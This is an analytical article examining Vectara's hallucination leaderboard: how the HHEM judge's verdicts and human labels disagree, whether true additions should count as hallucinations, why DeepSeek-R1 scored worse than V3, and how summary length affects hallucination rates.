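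In two of the collections, the human verdicts matched the average more closely than the minimum for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. Zhang and colleagues also found that all five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator then checked a small sample of the sentences that all five models had flagged and found that between 50% and 89% were unfaithful.

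This could make a strict judge look worse than it is. The collection with the 40% figure is part of AggreFact, where HHEM-2.1-Open appeared to wrongly flag about 15% of faithful summaries. Some of those false alarms may have been real errors that the annotators let pass. FaithBench was not part of the study. It is probably less vulnerable to this problem, because its annotators marked individual passages and the worst one determined each annotator's label for the summary.

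Human labels are also useful only if they measure the intended property. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examined tests that were supposed to measure factual correctness but used labels based on faithfulness. These labels often flagged answers for adding true details, and removing the added material cut the false-positive rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.

### Vectara's case for a small judge, and its interest in one

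GPT-4o agrees with people more often than HHEM-2.1-Open does, but it is slower and more expensive, and Vectara argues that judges based on general language models are unstable. When Vectara ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on RAGTruth with a prompt from the literature, their precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) came out nearly the reverse of what the RAGTruth researchers had reported. Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in between. A leaderboard that runs for years needs a judge that doesn't change without notice, and a company can keep its own model fixed.

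Factors other than the evidence can also affect a large judge's verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) report in *Faithful or Fabricated* that cues such as verbosity and a confident tone can change which of two summaries a language model picks, even when the summaries are identical. They did not test HHEM, a small classifier that may have similar weaknesses.

Speed matters less for a leaderboard, which grades each model's summaries only once. Vectara's early claim that HHEM was more accurate than GPT-4 was about the June 2023 version. GPT-4o has since done better than HHEM-2.1-Open on all four collections.

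Vectara also has a commercial interest in the leaderboard. Its announcement of the current board ends by recommending HHEM and a companion product that corrects hallucinations, and high hallucination rates for well-known models help sell both. The favorable figures for HHEM-2.3 come from a Vectara blog post that ends by offering readers a free trial. But Vectara staff also co-wrote the papers that reported HHEM's near-chance result on FaithBench and the 16 inversions, which the company could have left unpublished.

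## Does the score separate true additions from false claims?

The score does not separate true additions from false claims. Even a judge that never made a mistake would fail a summary for calling *Weekly Idol* a South Korean show, which is true but not in the source, just as it would fail one for including a made-up price. Researchers had already distinguished true additions from false ones years before Vectara launched its leaderboard.

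### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) classifies hallucinations by where the material comes from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents something in the document. One model's summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article mentioned him only as a rival candidate. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something the document does not contain, such as the first name "Nigel" for the politician Zac Goldsmith. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as neither.

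Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations can both be true. An article might mention Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two. If a journalist's summary then says "President Obama", Maynez and colleagues class that as an intrinsic hallucination, although it is correct. An extrinsic example from their study is a summary that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article never gave.

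Researchers tested how often hallucinations are true by having four models write one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the model, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained a hallucination, usually an extrinsic one. Annotators then checked the unfaithful summaries using Wikipedia and Google, and found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The best model, which was pretrained on a large body of text before being trained on summaries, also produced the most summaries that were unfaithful but true, at 7.8% of its output.

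The annotators also checked the BBC journalists' own summaries and found that 76.9% contained unsupported material. On a faithfulness leaderboard, the journalists would have ranked about level with the language models of 2020. This is because the dataset uses each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source text. The source text may therefore lack a full name or job title that the opening sentence gave.

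This also affects Vectara's original leaderboard, because about 27% of its documents came from this collection, according to Bao and colleagues. When a model adds a job title that is missing from one of these articles, it may only be restoring a detail the BBC originally published.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example of this kind, in which a BBC article refers only to "Mr Juncker" and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. They took 800 summaries of BBC articles by BART, another model from before ChatGPT, and checked each name, date and number separately. Of the 2,838 items, 862 came from outside the article, of which 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to verify. About half of the additions were true, compared with fewer than one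 in ten in the earlier study.

The two studies counted differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Maynez and colleagues judged whether each summary as a whole was true, so one error cancelled out a correct addition. For example, the summary that correctly gave 2016 also named a Conservative politician who does not exist. Cao and colleagues gave credit for each correct addition, but counted only names, dates and numbers.

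They also showed that software can partly tell true additions from false ones. For each item, they estimated how likely a language model was to write it with and without seeing the article. They expected the article to do little to raise the probability of a false item. A classifier using these two probabilities, along with whether the item appeared in the article, correctly labeled items as true or false 91% of the time. Using only word overlap with the article was correct 81% of the time.

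### How FaithBench's rankings change with the definition

FaithBench has three labels for hallucinated passages, which Vectara later used to examine R1's summaries as well.

- *Benign* passages are clearly absent from the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them, and a reader would find them acceptable. If the source gives the price of Tesla's Model S, a summary might add that Tesla makes it.
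- *Questionable* passages are ones that people could reasonably disagree about, such as changing a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours".
- *Unwanted* passages either contradict the source or are neither supported by it nor true. Bao and colleagues give the example of a text about goldfish and koi whose summary assigns the goldfish's weight to the koi.

"Unwanted" is close in meaning to "false", but a true summary can also be unwanted. If a passage claimed that water has a smell and a summary corrected it, the summary would count as unwanted because it contradicted its source.

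The ten models came from eight families, and Bao and colleagues mostly chose the smallest recent model in each, because people use the cheaper models more. These are the rates on the 75 hard articles, going by the worst label in each summary, with ranks in parentheses:

| Model | Unwanted only | All three labels | Nothing worse than benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 66.7% (2) | 13.3% |
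| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 61.3% (1) | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% (3) | 68.0% (3) | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 82.7% (7) | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% (5) | 77.3% (5) | 10.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 69.3% (4) | 5.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.3% (7) | 80.0% (6) | 5.3% |
| Command-R | 68.0% (8) | 92.0% (10) | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% (9) | 84.0% (8) | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% (10) | 85.3% (9) | 6.7% |

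Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote 36 summaries with an unwanted hallucination. Counting every label raises the totals to 62 for Claude and 51 for Llama. Someone who needs strict adherence to the source should therefore prefer Llama, while someone worried about false statements has no reason to prefer either based on these counts.

Qwen2.5 7B, the only Chinese model of the ten, instead falls from ninth to last when only unwanted hallucinations count, because 55 of its 64 bad summaries contained at least one. In the 2024 version of FaithBench, which had 660 summaries, it fell from seventh to ninth.

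Across all ten models, 424 of the 575 summaries with any hallucination had an unwanted one, and only 74 had nothing worse than a benign one. So harmless additions don't explain most of the failures on these documents. But each summary is labeled by its worst hallucination, so these counts miss true additions in summaries that also contain an error. The automatic judges also disagreed on these articles, and they may well be more likely to disagree about true additions than about plain inventions, so the benign share among ordinary documents could be quite different.

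### Checking newer models' additions on the web

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) argued that "benign" was too subjective a label. One FaithBench passage says that this is the Booker Prize's 46th year, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. Every annotator accepted the date as consistent with the source, although working it out requires outside knowledge.

VeriGray is a new collection built from FaithBench's documents. It keeps the old summaries without their labels and adds summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-8B, written with the original board's prompt. Two annotators searched the web to check any claim in a summary that the document did not support, and they could accept the claim as true only if they cited a reliable page.

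Their definitions use logical implication, written $\vDash$. Let $D$ be the document, $E$ the facts about the outside world, and $s$ a sentence in the summary.

- *Faithful*: $D \vDash s$.
- *Out-dependent*: $D \nvDash s$, but $E \cup D \vDash s$. The sentence is true, but confirming it takes outside knowledge.
- *Contradicting*: $D \vDash \neg s$.
- *Fabricated*: the document does not contradict the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do not support it either.

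Of 2,044 sentences, about 74% were faithful to the document, 9% were out-dependent (true but not supported by the document), 12% were fabricated and 3% contradicted the document. More than a third of the unsupported sentences were therefore true.

The mix varied greatly between models. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were fabricated or contradicting, and another 16% were in a "not sure" group. That group consists of out-dependent sentences and ambiguous ones, though ambiguous sentences made up less than 1% of the whole collection. A strict source-only rule could therefore fail up to 22% of GPT-5's sentences, while a test for falsehood would fail about 6%. DeepSeek-V3-0324 also had 16% in the "not sure" group. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had 32% of its sentences fabricated or contradicting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest such share, 3%, which fits with the large share of benign additions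 in its FaithBench summaries.

Even with formal definitions, the boundary between paraphrase and new information partly depends on the reader. One article says that Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person "to wear a green jacket" in 1963, and a summary says that he won the Masters. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase, since the winner receives a green jacket, but it would be new information to anyone else. Ding and colleagues label the summary's claim out-dependent.

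Automatic judges don't apply the source-only rule consistently to such sentences. Ding and colleagues found that language models used as judges mostly misclassified out-dependent sentences as faithful. FaithJudge, which is given human annotations of other summaries of the same article, is not much better. Tamber and colleagues report that it passed 50 of 84 benign summaries and failed the other 34. Given the choice of "consistent", "benign" or "unwanted", it labeled only 10 of the 84 as benign.

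HHEM has also been inconsistent. Version 1.0 passed the *Boyhood* summary that named the director, but version 2.1 failed it. So a published hallucination rate probably counts some of a model's true additions as hallucinations but not others. We can't correct the rate by subtracting the model's share of benign hallucinations on another test.

### Conclusions that follow from the text

Inferences should be considered separately because they add no outside facts. One VeriGray document says that the city of Eugene was awarded the 2021 athletics world championships, and that Osaka's 2007 championships were "also awarded without a bidding process". A summary says that Eugene was not the first city to be given a championship without bidding. The document doesn't say this directly, but it must be true if the document is. Ding and colleagues count the summary's sentence as faithful, and 13% of their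 sentences were of this type. It would still break the current leaderboard's ban on inference.

Other inferences are reasonable but not certain. Bao and colleagues describe a passage about the University of Mississippi, where 23% of students belong to minorities and international students come from 90 nations. A summary says the university has "a diverse student body". They label this a benign hallucination because the passage never assesses diversity, but someone else could fairly call it an ordinary summary of the figures.

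Researchers instruct judge models to allow different degrees of inference. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), the judge accepts direct inferences if they are strictly logical and use only the text. The judge in *Averaging Bias* accepts only what the source states or "trivially" entails, and must fail a sentence if its support is uncertain. *AgenticSum* (2026), on clinical note summaries, requires explicit support and forbids plausible inference. The sentence about Eugene should pass the first test and probably the second, but it might fail the third. The one about Mississippi would probably fail all three.

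HHEM never receives the ban. If it rejects a sound conclusion drawn by a model, readers can't tell from the published rate whether the model or HHEM made the error.

### Should true additions count as failures?

There is a good case for counting true additions as hallucinations. Vectara tells every model to use only the passage, so a model that adds a true fact has broken that instruction. A business that gives the same instruction has good reason to care how often a model will ignore it. The judge prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) applies a similar rule. It lets a model use its own knowledge, even when nobody can verify it, unless the task implies that the response must be based on the supplied text, and it gives summarization as an example of such a task.

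In some settings, a true addition can also do harm. Suppose a doctor's note lists the drug metformin but gives no diagnosis. A model that adds "type 2 diabetes" will usually be right, because that is the drug's main use. But doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome, and readers of the summary may think the doctor recorded a diagnosis of diabetes. This is presumably why *AgenticSum* doesn't allow its checker to rely on clinical knowledge. A lawyer who uses a model to summarize a contract has the same problem if the model adds a clause that such contracts usually contain. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) describes a similar failure in advice to students, where a model adds plausible entry requirements to the ones in its references.

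A model that makes true additions will sometimes make false ones too, and the reader can't tell them apart without checking. In VeriGray, fabricated and contradicting sentences outnumbered the true additions by about 15 to 9. Facts also go out of date. Juncker's term as Commission president ended in 2019, so a model that automatically called him president would be wrong when summarizing later events.

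The last argument for a source-only rule is that a judge has to determine what is true before it can credit true additions, and its own knowledge may be wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested language models that marked answers against a supplied reference answer. When the reference conflicted with a model's own knowledge, the model tended to follow that knowledge instead. The problem nearly disappeared when the reference was replaced with one that matched the model's knowledge. A judge that could use its own knowledge to excuse additions might carry such errors into the leaderboard. With a source-only rule, anyone who has the document can check the verdict.

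These are good reasons to have a source-only test and to count true additions as failures on it. They justify using the hallucination rate to measure how well a model keeps to the source, but they don't show that a failing summary contains anything false. GPT-5's figures in VeriGray suggest that the hallucination rate can be much higher than the rate of false claims.

The source-only rule also suits some readers better than others. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers about whether true additions should count against a summary, but they themselves accepted factual hallucinations that improved it. Cao and colleagues similarly argued that Juncker's title gives readers useful background. Allowing such additions seems right for someone reading the news but wrong for someone checking a medical record.

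### Tests that grade truth or severity

Some recent tests report truth or severity separately. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) describes a test in which models answer questions about a neighborhood using a short brief of computed facts. Each claim gets one label for its source and another for its correctness. In an invented example about central Paris, "8,440 residents" correctly restates the brief, while "over 90 restaurants" misreads it, since the brief lists 79. Neither the name "Marais" nor "three metro stations" appears in the brief. The name is correct, so it counts as "recall", while the station count has no support and counts as a hallucination. Recall broke no rule because the test allowed models to use general knowledge where the brief gave no information.

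Perez used Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge and compared it with a human annotator on 2,203 claims. They assigned the same category, out of four, to 85.0% of the claims, and agreed on whether a claim was acceptable or an error for 91.6%. When the models were ranked by error rate, the judge's ranking and the human's had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests that a current model can separate true additions from false claims, at least when the source is a compact list of facts. News articles and contracts would probably be harder.

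Other tests grade how serious an error is. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, sorts invented content into three tiers, from most to least serious: medicines, which can directly harm a patient; clinical values; and administrative details, which are "wrong, not dangerous". It counts each tier separately because a blended rate would hide the difference in consequences. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a judge that sorts errors in summaries of financial texts into ten types, including wrong numbers and unsupported inferences, and rates severity from "none" to "high".

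Vectara could add a similar breakdown without checking every summary. For a model with a 10% hallucination rate on the current board, Vectara would need to fact-check only the 770 or so summaries that HHEM flagged. That is still nearly twice as many as in all of VeriGray, and Vectara would have to repeat the work for every model.

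## Why did DeepSeek-R1 score nearly four times worse than DeepSeek-V3?

R1 seems to have scored worse mainly because it added true details that were missing from the documents. The two models share a base, so they differ mostly in their later training. Vectara published two short studies comparing them after R1's release in January 2025. The second includes a check by human annotators, so it is the best direct evidence on whether R1's score is an artifact of the metric.

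### Other judges found a much smaller gap

HHEM marked 14.3% of R1's summaries as hallucinated, compared with 3.9% of V3's. On 1,000 documents, that is about 143 summaries against 39. R1's summaries were shorter on average (77 words against 88), so writing more doesn't explain its higher rate.

A quirk of HHEM could have produced the gap. In its first study, Vectara therefore also graded the summaries with the method from FACTS Grounding, using that leaderboard's three large language models two at a time:

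| Judge | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% |

Every pair of judges also rated R1 worse than V3, which is some evidence that R1's worse ranking isn't due to a flaw peculiar to HHEM. But the pairs found only 11 to 14 more failures per 1,000 documents for R1 than for V3, making R1's failure rate about 1.5 times V3's, compared with 3.7 times under HHEM.

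Vectara called R1's rates "significantly higher" under every method, but chance could explain differences this small. If we treat the two models' summaries as independent samples, the margin of error on a difference of this kind is about 1.6 percentage points. The three pairs are also not three separate confirmations, because each judge appears in two of them. (When Vectara compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the large models reversed HHEM's ranking.)

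HHEM's scores suggest that the gap comes from a minority of R1's summaries. The median score was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so their typical summaries were about equally well supported. But R1's mean was lower, at 0.82 against 0.92, and its scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 against 0.06. Vectara guessed that R1 wrote many more borderline summaries, but the wide spread could equally come from some summaries scoring close to zero.

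V3's standard deviation of 0.06 also looks wrong. If the mean is 0.92 and 3.9% of scores are below 0.5, the standard deviation must be more than 0.08.

### What the human annotators found

For its second study, Vectara randomly chose 50 articles for which HHEM had failed one model's summary and passed the other's. Five annotators reviewed the summaries and classified the hallucinations as benign or not, following FaithBench:

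| | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

R1 did add unsupported material more often than V3, as HHEM's scores indicated. But benign hallucinations account for 26 of R1's 27 additional hallucinated summaries.

Vectara calls it "overhelping" when R1 adds details that are not in the source passage. One of its examples is the "South Korean" in R1's summary of *Weekly Idol*. In the "elaborate grow house" item, R1 wrote "cannabis", as PaLM did, but did not make up a price. R1 also called the film *Rio* "animated" and named COVID-19 when summarizing a passage that gave worldwide case counts without naming the disease.

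Several of these documents read like fragments. The grow-house item begins with "The plants", as if an earlier sentence had identified them. If it comes from the BBC collection, whose articles lack their opening sentences, R1 may only have been filling in missing context. R1 might add less to complete documents, which have fewer such gaps.

### How much of the gap could be false claims?

The 50 articles bear directly on the headline figures. Of $n$ documents, let $a$ be the number where HHEM failed both models' summaries, $b$ the number where it failed only R1's, and $c$ the number where it failed only V3's. Then

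$$\text{R1's rate} - \text{V3's rate} = \frac{(a+b)-(a+c)}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

Documents where both models failed or both passed don't affect the gap between their HHEM scores, so the whole gap comes from documents where only one failed, like the ones Vectara sampled. On 1,000 documents, $b-c$ is about 104. Since $c$ can't exceed V3's 39 failures, there were between 104 and 182 such documents, and Vectara's annotators saw between a quarter and a half of them.

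If only non-benign hallucinations count, R1 had one more failure than V3 in 50 summaries. At that rate, R1 would have two to four extra failures across all 104 to 182 documents, a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points instead of 10.4.

This estimate is rough because the sample is small. The non-benign shares were 26% for R1 and 24% for V3, with a margin of error of about 17 points on the difference, so R1's share could be as much as 19 points higher than V3's. Even then, non-benign hallucinations would add at most 35 failures across these documents, or 3.5 percentage points, which is about a third of HHEM's gap. False claims are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference in scores, although the sample is too small to establish that R1 and V3 made equally many.

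A more serious limitation is that the annotators saw none of the 800 or more documents for which HHEM classified both models' summaries the same way. Those documents don't contribute to the gap HHEM measured, but they could contain a real difference between the models that HHEM missed.

HHEM missed some hallucinations in the sample, since it flagged only 50 summaries, exactly one in each pair, while the annotators found 65 that contained hallucinations. Vectara reports that HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. If those percentages refer to the same 50 pairs, they disagreed on six of R1's summaries and 15 of V3's. For the totals to match, HHEM must have missed 18 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged three. Even if all three false alarms were V3's, HHEM missed at least 12 of V3's 19 hallucinated summaries.

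This means V3's 3.9% was too low. If HHEM missed V3's hallucinations at the same rate in the other documents where it flagged only R1's summary, V3's rate would rise to about 7%. R1 may also have had many undetected hallucinations in the documents nobody checked, so we don't know the true ratio between the models' rates.

Vectara ran the study itself and does not report whether the annotators knew which model had written each summary, or how often they agreed. It warns that its sampling method may have inflated the benign share of R1's hallucinations, which was 72%. Still, the result seems unlikely to be self-serving, because it weakened Vectara's own headline about R1.

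### The judge decides whether true additions count

Vectara also tested whether a large language model would notice what the annotators had noticed. It tried three prompts, and measured how often each judge's verdict matched the human one:

| Judge | Agreement on R1's summaries | Agreement on V3's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| Large model, plain question | 14% | 63% |
| Large model, FACTS prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 17% | 67% |
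| Large model, checking sentence by sentence | 78% | 62% |

The annotators found four of R1's 50 summaries free of hallucinations, so a judge that passed every summary would have agreed with them 8% of the time. With the plain question, the judge agreed with them 14% of the time. Telling it to check the summary sentence by sentence raised agreement to 78%, so it must have caught at least 22 of the 33 benign cases. Whether additions like "South Korean" count toward a model's hallucination rate therefore depends on the judge, and even on the wording of its prompt.

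This probably explains most of the contrast in Vectara's first study. The large models there used the FACTS method, so they would have passed most of R1's true additions, while HHEM failed them.

However, the large models' smaller gap doesn't reliably measure the real gap in false claims. With 14% agreement, the judge given the plain question can have flagged at most seven of R1's 46 hallucinated summaries, so it missed at least six of the 13 non-benign ones.

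Vectara concluded that HHEM is particularly good at catching benign hallucinations. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because HHEM's verdicts determined the sample. Most of R1's summaries were included only because HHEM had failed them, and a benign addition that HHEM passed could be included only if HHEM had failed V3's summary of the same article. The 88% means people usually agreed when HHEM failed an R1 summary, but it doesn't measure how many benign additions HHEM misses. Failing every R1 summary in the sample would have produced 92% agreement, and passing every V3 summary 62%.

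Vectara also calculated which words most influenced HHEM's score in three examples, and reports that they were the added ones, such as "animated". This suggests that HHEM's scores depended on the right words, at least in the examples Vectara chose to show.

### Was the reasoning to blame?

R1's reasoning might lead it to add information that isn't in the document. To test this, Vectara put R1's reasoning for each document into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, compared with 3.9% without the reasoning. When Vectara instead added only "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt, the rate fell to 1.5%.

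Vectara says both methods reduced V3's hallucination rate. The drop to 1.5% is larger than chance would normally produce, but the drop to 3.3% is not. It is safer to conclude that R1's reasoning did not make V3 hallucinate more.

This is evidence against the idea that R1's reasoning contains many errors that any model would copy into its summary, and it suggests that thinking before summarizing is not harmful in itself. However, V3 may have left out the unsupported details in R1's reasoning that R1 tends to include. Or R1 may add such details only when it writes the final summary. A more informative test would have had R1 summarize without its reasoning, or with V3's.

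The experiment also leaves open whether R1's reasoning training changed how it writes. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) argues that rewarding only correct final answers encourages hallucination. A model trained this way gets no credit for accurate intermediate steps and has to keep trying varied outputs to find ones that earn a reward. It can also get stuck on a confident wrong answer, because an answer that never earns a reward gives no signal about how to improve.

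Li and Ng found that R1 did worse than V3 on three tests of factual questions. They examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 didn't, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. Vectara, by contrast, found that R1's reasoning didn't make V3's summaries worse. Both findings could be correct, because summarizing a short news item requires little reasoning. R1's training also included rewards based on human preferences, which Li and Ng's theory doesn't cover. A preference for helpful, informative answers seems at least as likely to produce "overhelping", though nobody has tested this on R1.

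### R1 and V3 on other tests

If R1 were simply a less truthful model than V3, it should do worse wherever facts matter, but results from other tests are mixed.

The strongest evidence against R1 comes from long answers written from memory. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on six sets of prompts, such as requests for biographies. Software split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. On average, the search results supported 44.7% of R1's claims and 55.0% of V3's, and R1 did worse on all six sets. R1 also made fewer supported claims per answer, 27.0 against 30.7, so its lower accuracy did not come from giving more detail. The researchers did not have people check the software's verdicts, but the ten-point gap is in the same direction as Vectara's and suggests that R1 has a real weakness when it writes at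 length from memory.

R1 does better than V3 on short factual questions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly and V3 answered 23.8%. On TriviaQA, an easier set, R1 scored 79.0% and V3 scored 76.8%. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps a model recall relevant knowledge before it answers.

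Two other comparisons use supplied text, so they are closer to Vectara's test. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports an experiment with 100 questions, each paired with a passage containing a false answer. R1 and V3 both followed the passage 78% of the time. R1 therefore seems no more likely than V3 to overrule a document, which fits with Vectara's finding that R1 mostly adds to documents.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Not?*, had the models summarize conversations. One of their measures, BARTScore, is the average log-probability that a separate language model assigns to each word of the summary after reading the source:

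$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the words (or pieces of words) in the summary. R1 scored −2.40 on both sets of everyday conversations, while V3 scored −2.03 and −1.92. The summaries were nearly the same length, so R1's wording was harder to predict from the source. Added information or freer paraphrasing could explain this, and BARTScore can't distinguish the two.

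### What happened to later DeepSeek models

In May 2026, Digital Today's *DeepSeek R1 hallucination rate quadruples versus V3 after stronger reasoning* was still presenting the 14.3% figure as a possible warning for AI agents that trade cryptocurrency. By then, DeepSeek had released several newer models, and Vectara had tested three of them on the original board. The release dates come from DeepSeek (2025) and the other figures from Vectara:

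| Model | Released | Hallucination rate | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | September 2024 | 2.4% | 83 words |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.9% | 88 words |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 14.3% | 77 words |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 8.0% | 79 words |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 7.7% | 139 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 5.5% | 78 words |

V3-0324, an update of V3, had double V3's hallucination rate even though it isn't a reasoning model. R1-0528, an update of R1, had about half of R1's rate despite writing much longer summaries. By May 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models were therefore level on this test, and the fourfold gap applied only to the first releases.

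R1-0528's hallucination rate on Vectara's board was 46% lower than R1's. According to GDN Online, DeepSeek said on WeChat that R1-0528 hallucinated about 45% to 50% less than R1 when rewriting and summarizing. HHEM's totals don't show whether R1-0528 added fewer true claims, fewer false ones or both.

R1-0528 also did far better under a different judge. HHEM had ranked it below GPT-4o, but Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) ranked it fourth of 46 models in July 2025, with an overall hallucination rate of 9.8%, while GPT-4o was fifteenth with 15.9%. Counting only summaries, FaithJudge found hallucinations in 27 of 222 from R1-0528 and 44 from GPT-4o.

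Part of this reversal may be because FaithJudge often accepts true additions. Its prompt also explicitly forbids external knowledge and inferred details, whereas the original board's prompt only required models to stick to the passage. R1-0528 may add less under the stricter prompt. Running R1-0528 on the original board's documents with that prompt, and grading the summaries with HHEM, would show how much the wording matters.

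## Do longer summaries and reasoning models get worse scores?

Models that write longer summaries tend to have higher hallucination rates, but length can't explain why DeepSeek's R1 hallucinated more than V3, because R1's summaries were shorter. Whether reasoning models do worse depends on the leaderboard. They ranked anywhere from fourth to near the bottom on the original leaderboard, while several of the best-known ones have rates above 10% on the current one.

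### Why length should matter

Suppose a summary fails if any one of its $n$ statements is unsupported, and each has a probability $q$ of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are supported is $(1-q)^n$, so the chance that the summary fails is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1%, a summary with five statements fails 4.9% of the time, one with ten fails 9.6% of the time, and one with twenty fails 18.2% of the time. The model's hallucination rate nearly doubles each time the number of statements doubles, even though its error rate per statement stays the same.

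Real summaries won't follow this formula exactly. Errors probably cluster, since a confusing document may cause several mistakes in one summary, which still count as a single failure. HHEM also scores the summary as a whole instead of checking each statement, so an unsupported clause may affect the score less in a 200-word summary than in a 40-word one. Both effects would make the penalty for length smaller than the formula gives. But a model that keeps writing may run out of main points and move on to details it is more likely to get wrong, which would make the penalty larger.

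### Length and scores on the original board

The original board's table from August 2025 lists a hallucination rate and an average summary length for 161 models (counting different settings of the same model separately). The median hallucination rate was 4.5% for the 18 models whose summaries averaged under 65 words and about 8.7% for the 18 whose summaries averaged at least 100 words.

Summaries in the long group were about twice as long as those in the short group, and the formula predicts that doubling the number of statements would raise a rate of 4.5% to 8.8%. The close match is partly luck, though. The median model in the whole table wrote about 80 words, over a third more than the short group, so the formula predicts a rate of about 6%. The actual median rate was 4.5%, the same as for the short group. The long group also includes several small or old models, such as Gemma 7B and Llama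 2 7B, that might have done badly at any length.

Comparing versions of one model avoids some of this problem. Summaries by IBM's Granite 3.0 8B averaged 74 words and had a hallucination rate of 6.5%, while those by Granite 3.2 8B averaged 120 words and had a rate of 8.7%. The formula predicts 10.3% for the later version, so length could account for the whole increase. From 3.0 to 3.2, the 2B model's average rose from 82 to 118 words and its rate from 8.8% to 16.5%. The formula predicts 12.4%, so length could account for about half of that increase.

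QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the highest average summary length in the table, at 201.5 words, and a hallucination rate of 16.1%. Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same company, averaged 67.9 words and had a rate of 3.0%. If Qwen2.5-32B had written summaries about three times as long with the same chance of error per word, its rate under the formula would be about 8.6%. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between the two models.

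We can use the same method to estimate each model's rate at a standard length. If the number of statements is proportional to the number of words, a model with rate $p$ and average length $L$ would have this rate at 80 words:

$$1-(1-p)^{80/L}$$

| Model | Average length (words) | Published rate | Estimated rate at 80 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.2 | 3.9% | 3.5% |
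| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 138.9 | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 201.5 | 16.1% | 6.7% |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 140.8 | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1 | 14.3% | 14.8% |

The adjustment more than halves QwQ's rate and brings R1-0528 close to V3, but it raises the ratio of the original R1's rate to V3's from 3.7 to 4.2. These estimates are crude, but no plausible correction for length would shrink the gap between the original R1 and V3.

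Many other models don't fit the pattern either. Google's Flan-T5-large wrote summaries averaging only 21 words but had a hallucination rate of 18.3%. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote summaries of similar length (108.5 and 116 words), but their rates were 16.3% and 4.5%. Models clearly differ much more in how often they get a statement wrong than in how many statements they make.

Long summaries can also score very well on the current board. In March 2026, the top model's summaries averaged 172.4 words, and its hallucination rate was 1.8%. If we assume about 15 words per statement, each summary has 11 or 12 statements, and each statement has about a 0.16% chance of being unsupported. The equivalent figure for R1 on the original board is about 3%. The two boards use different documents and judges, so we shouldn't read much into the exact ratio.

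### Copying is safe

A model can write long summaries without being penalized if $q$ is close to zero, and the easiest way to achieve that is to copy. The document almost always supports a sentence copied from it word for word, though the sentence can still mislead if it begins with "he" and follows a sentence about someone else. A model that copied the first fifth of every article on the current board would stay within the length cap and get close to a perfect score, even if an article's main finding came at the end.

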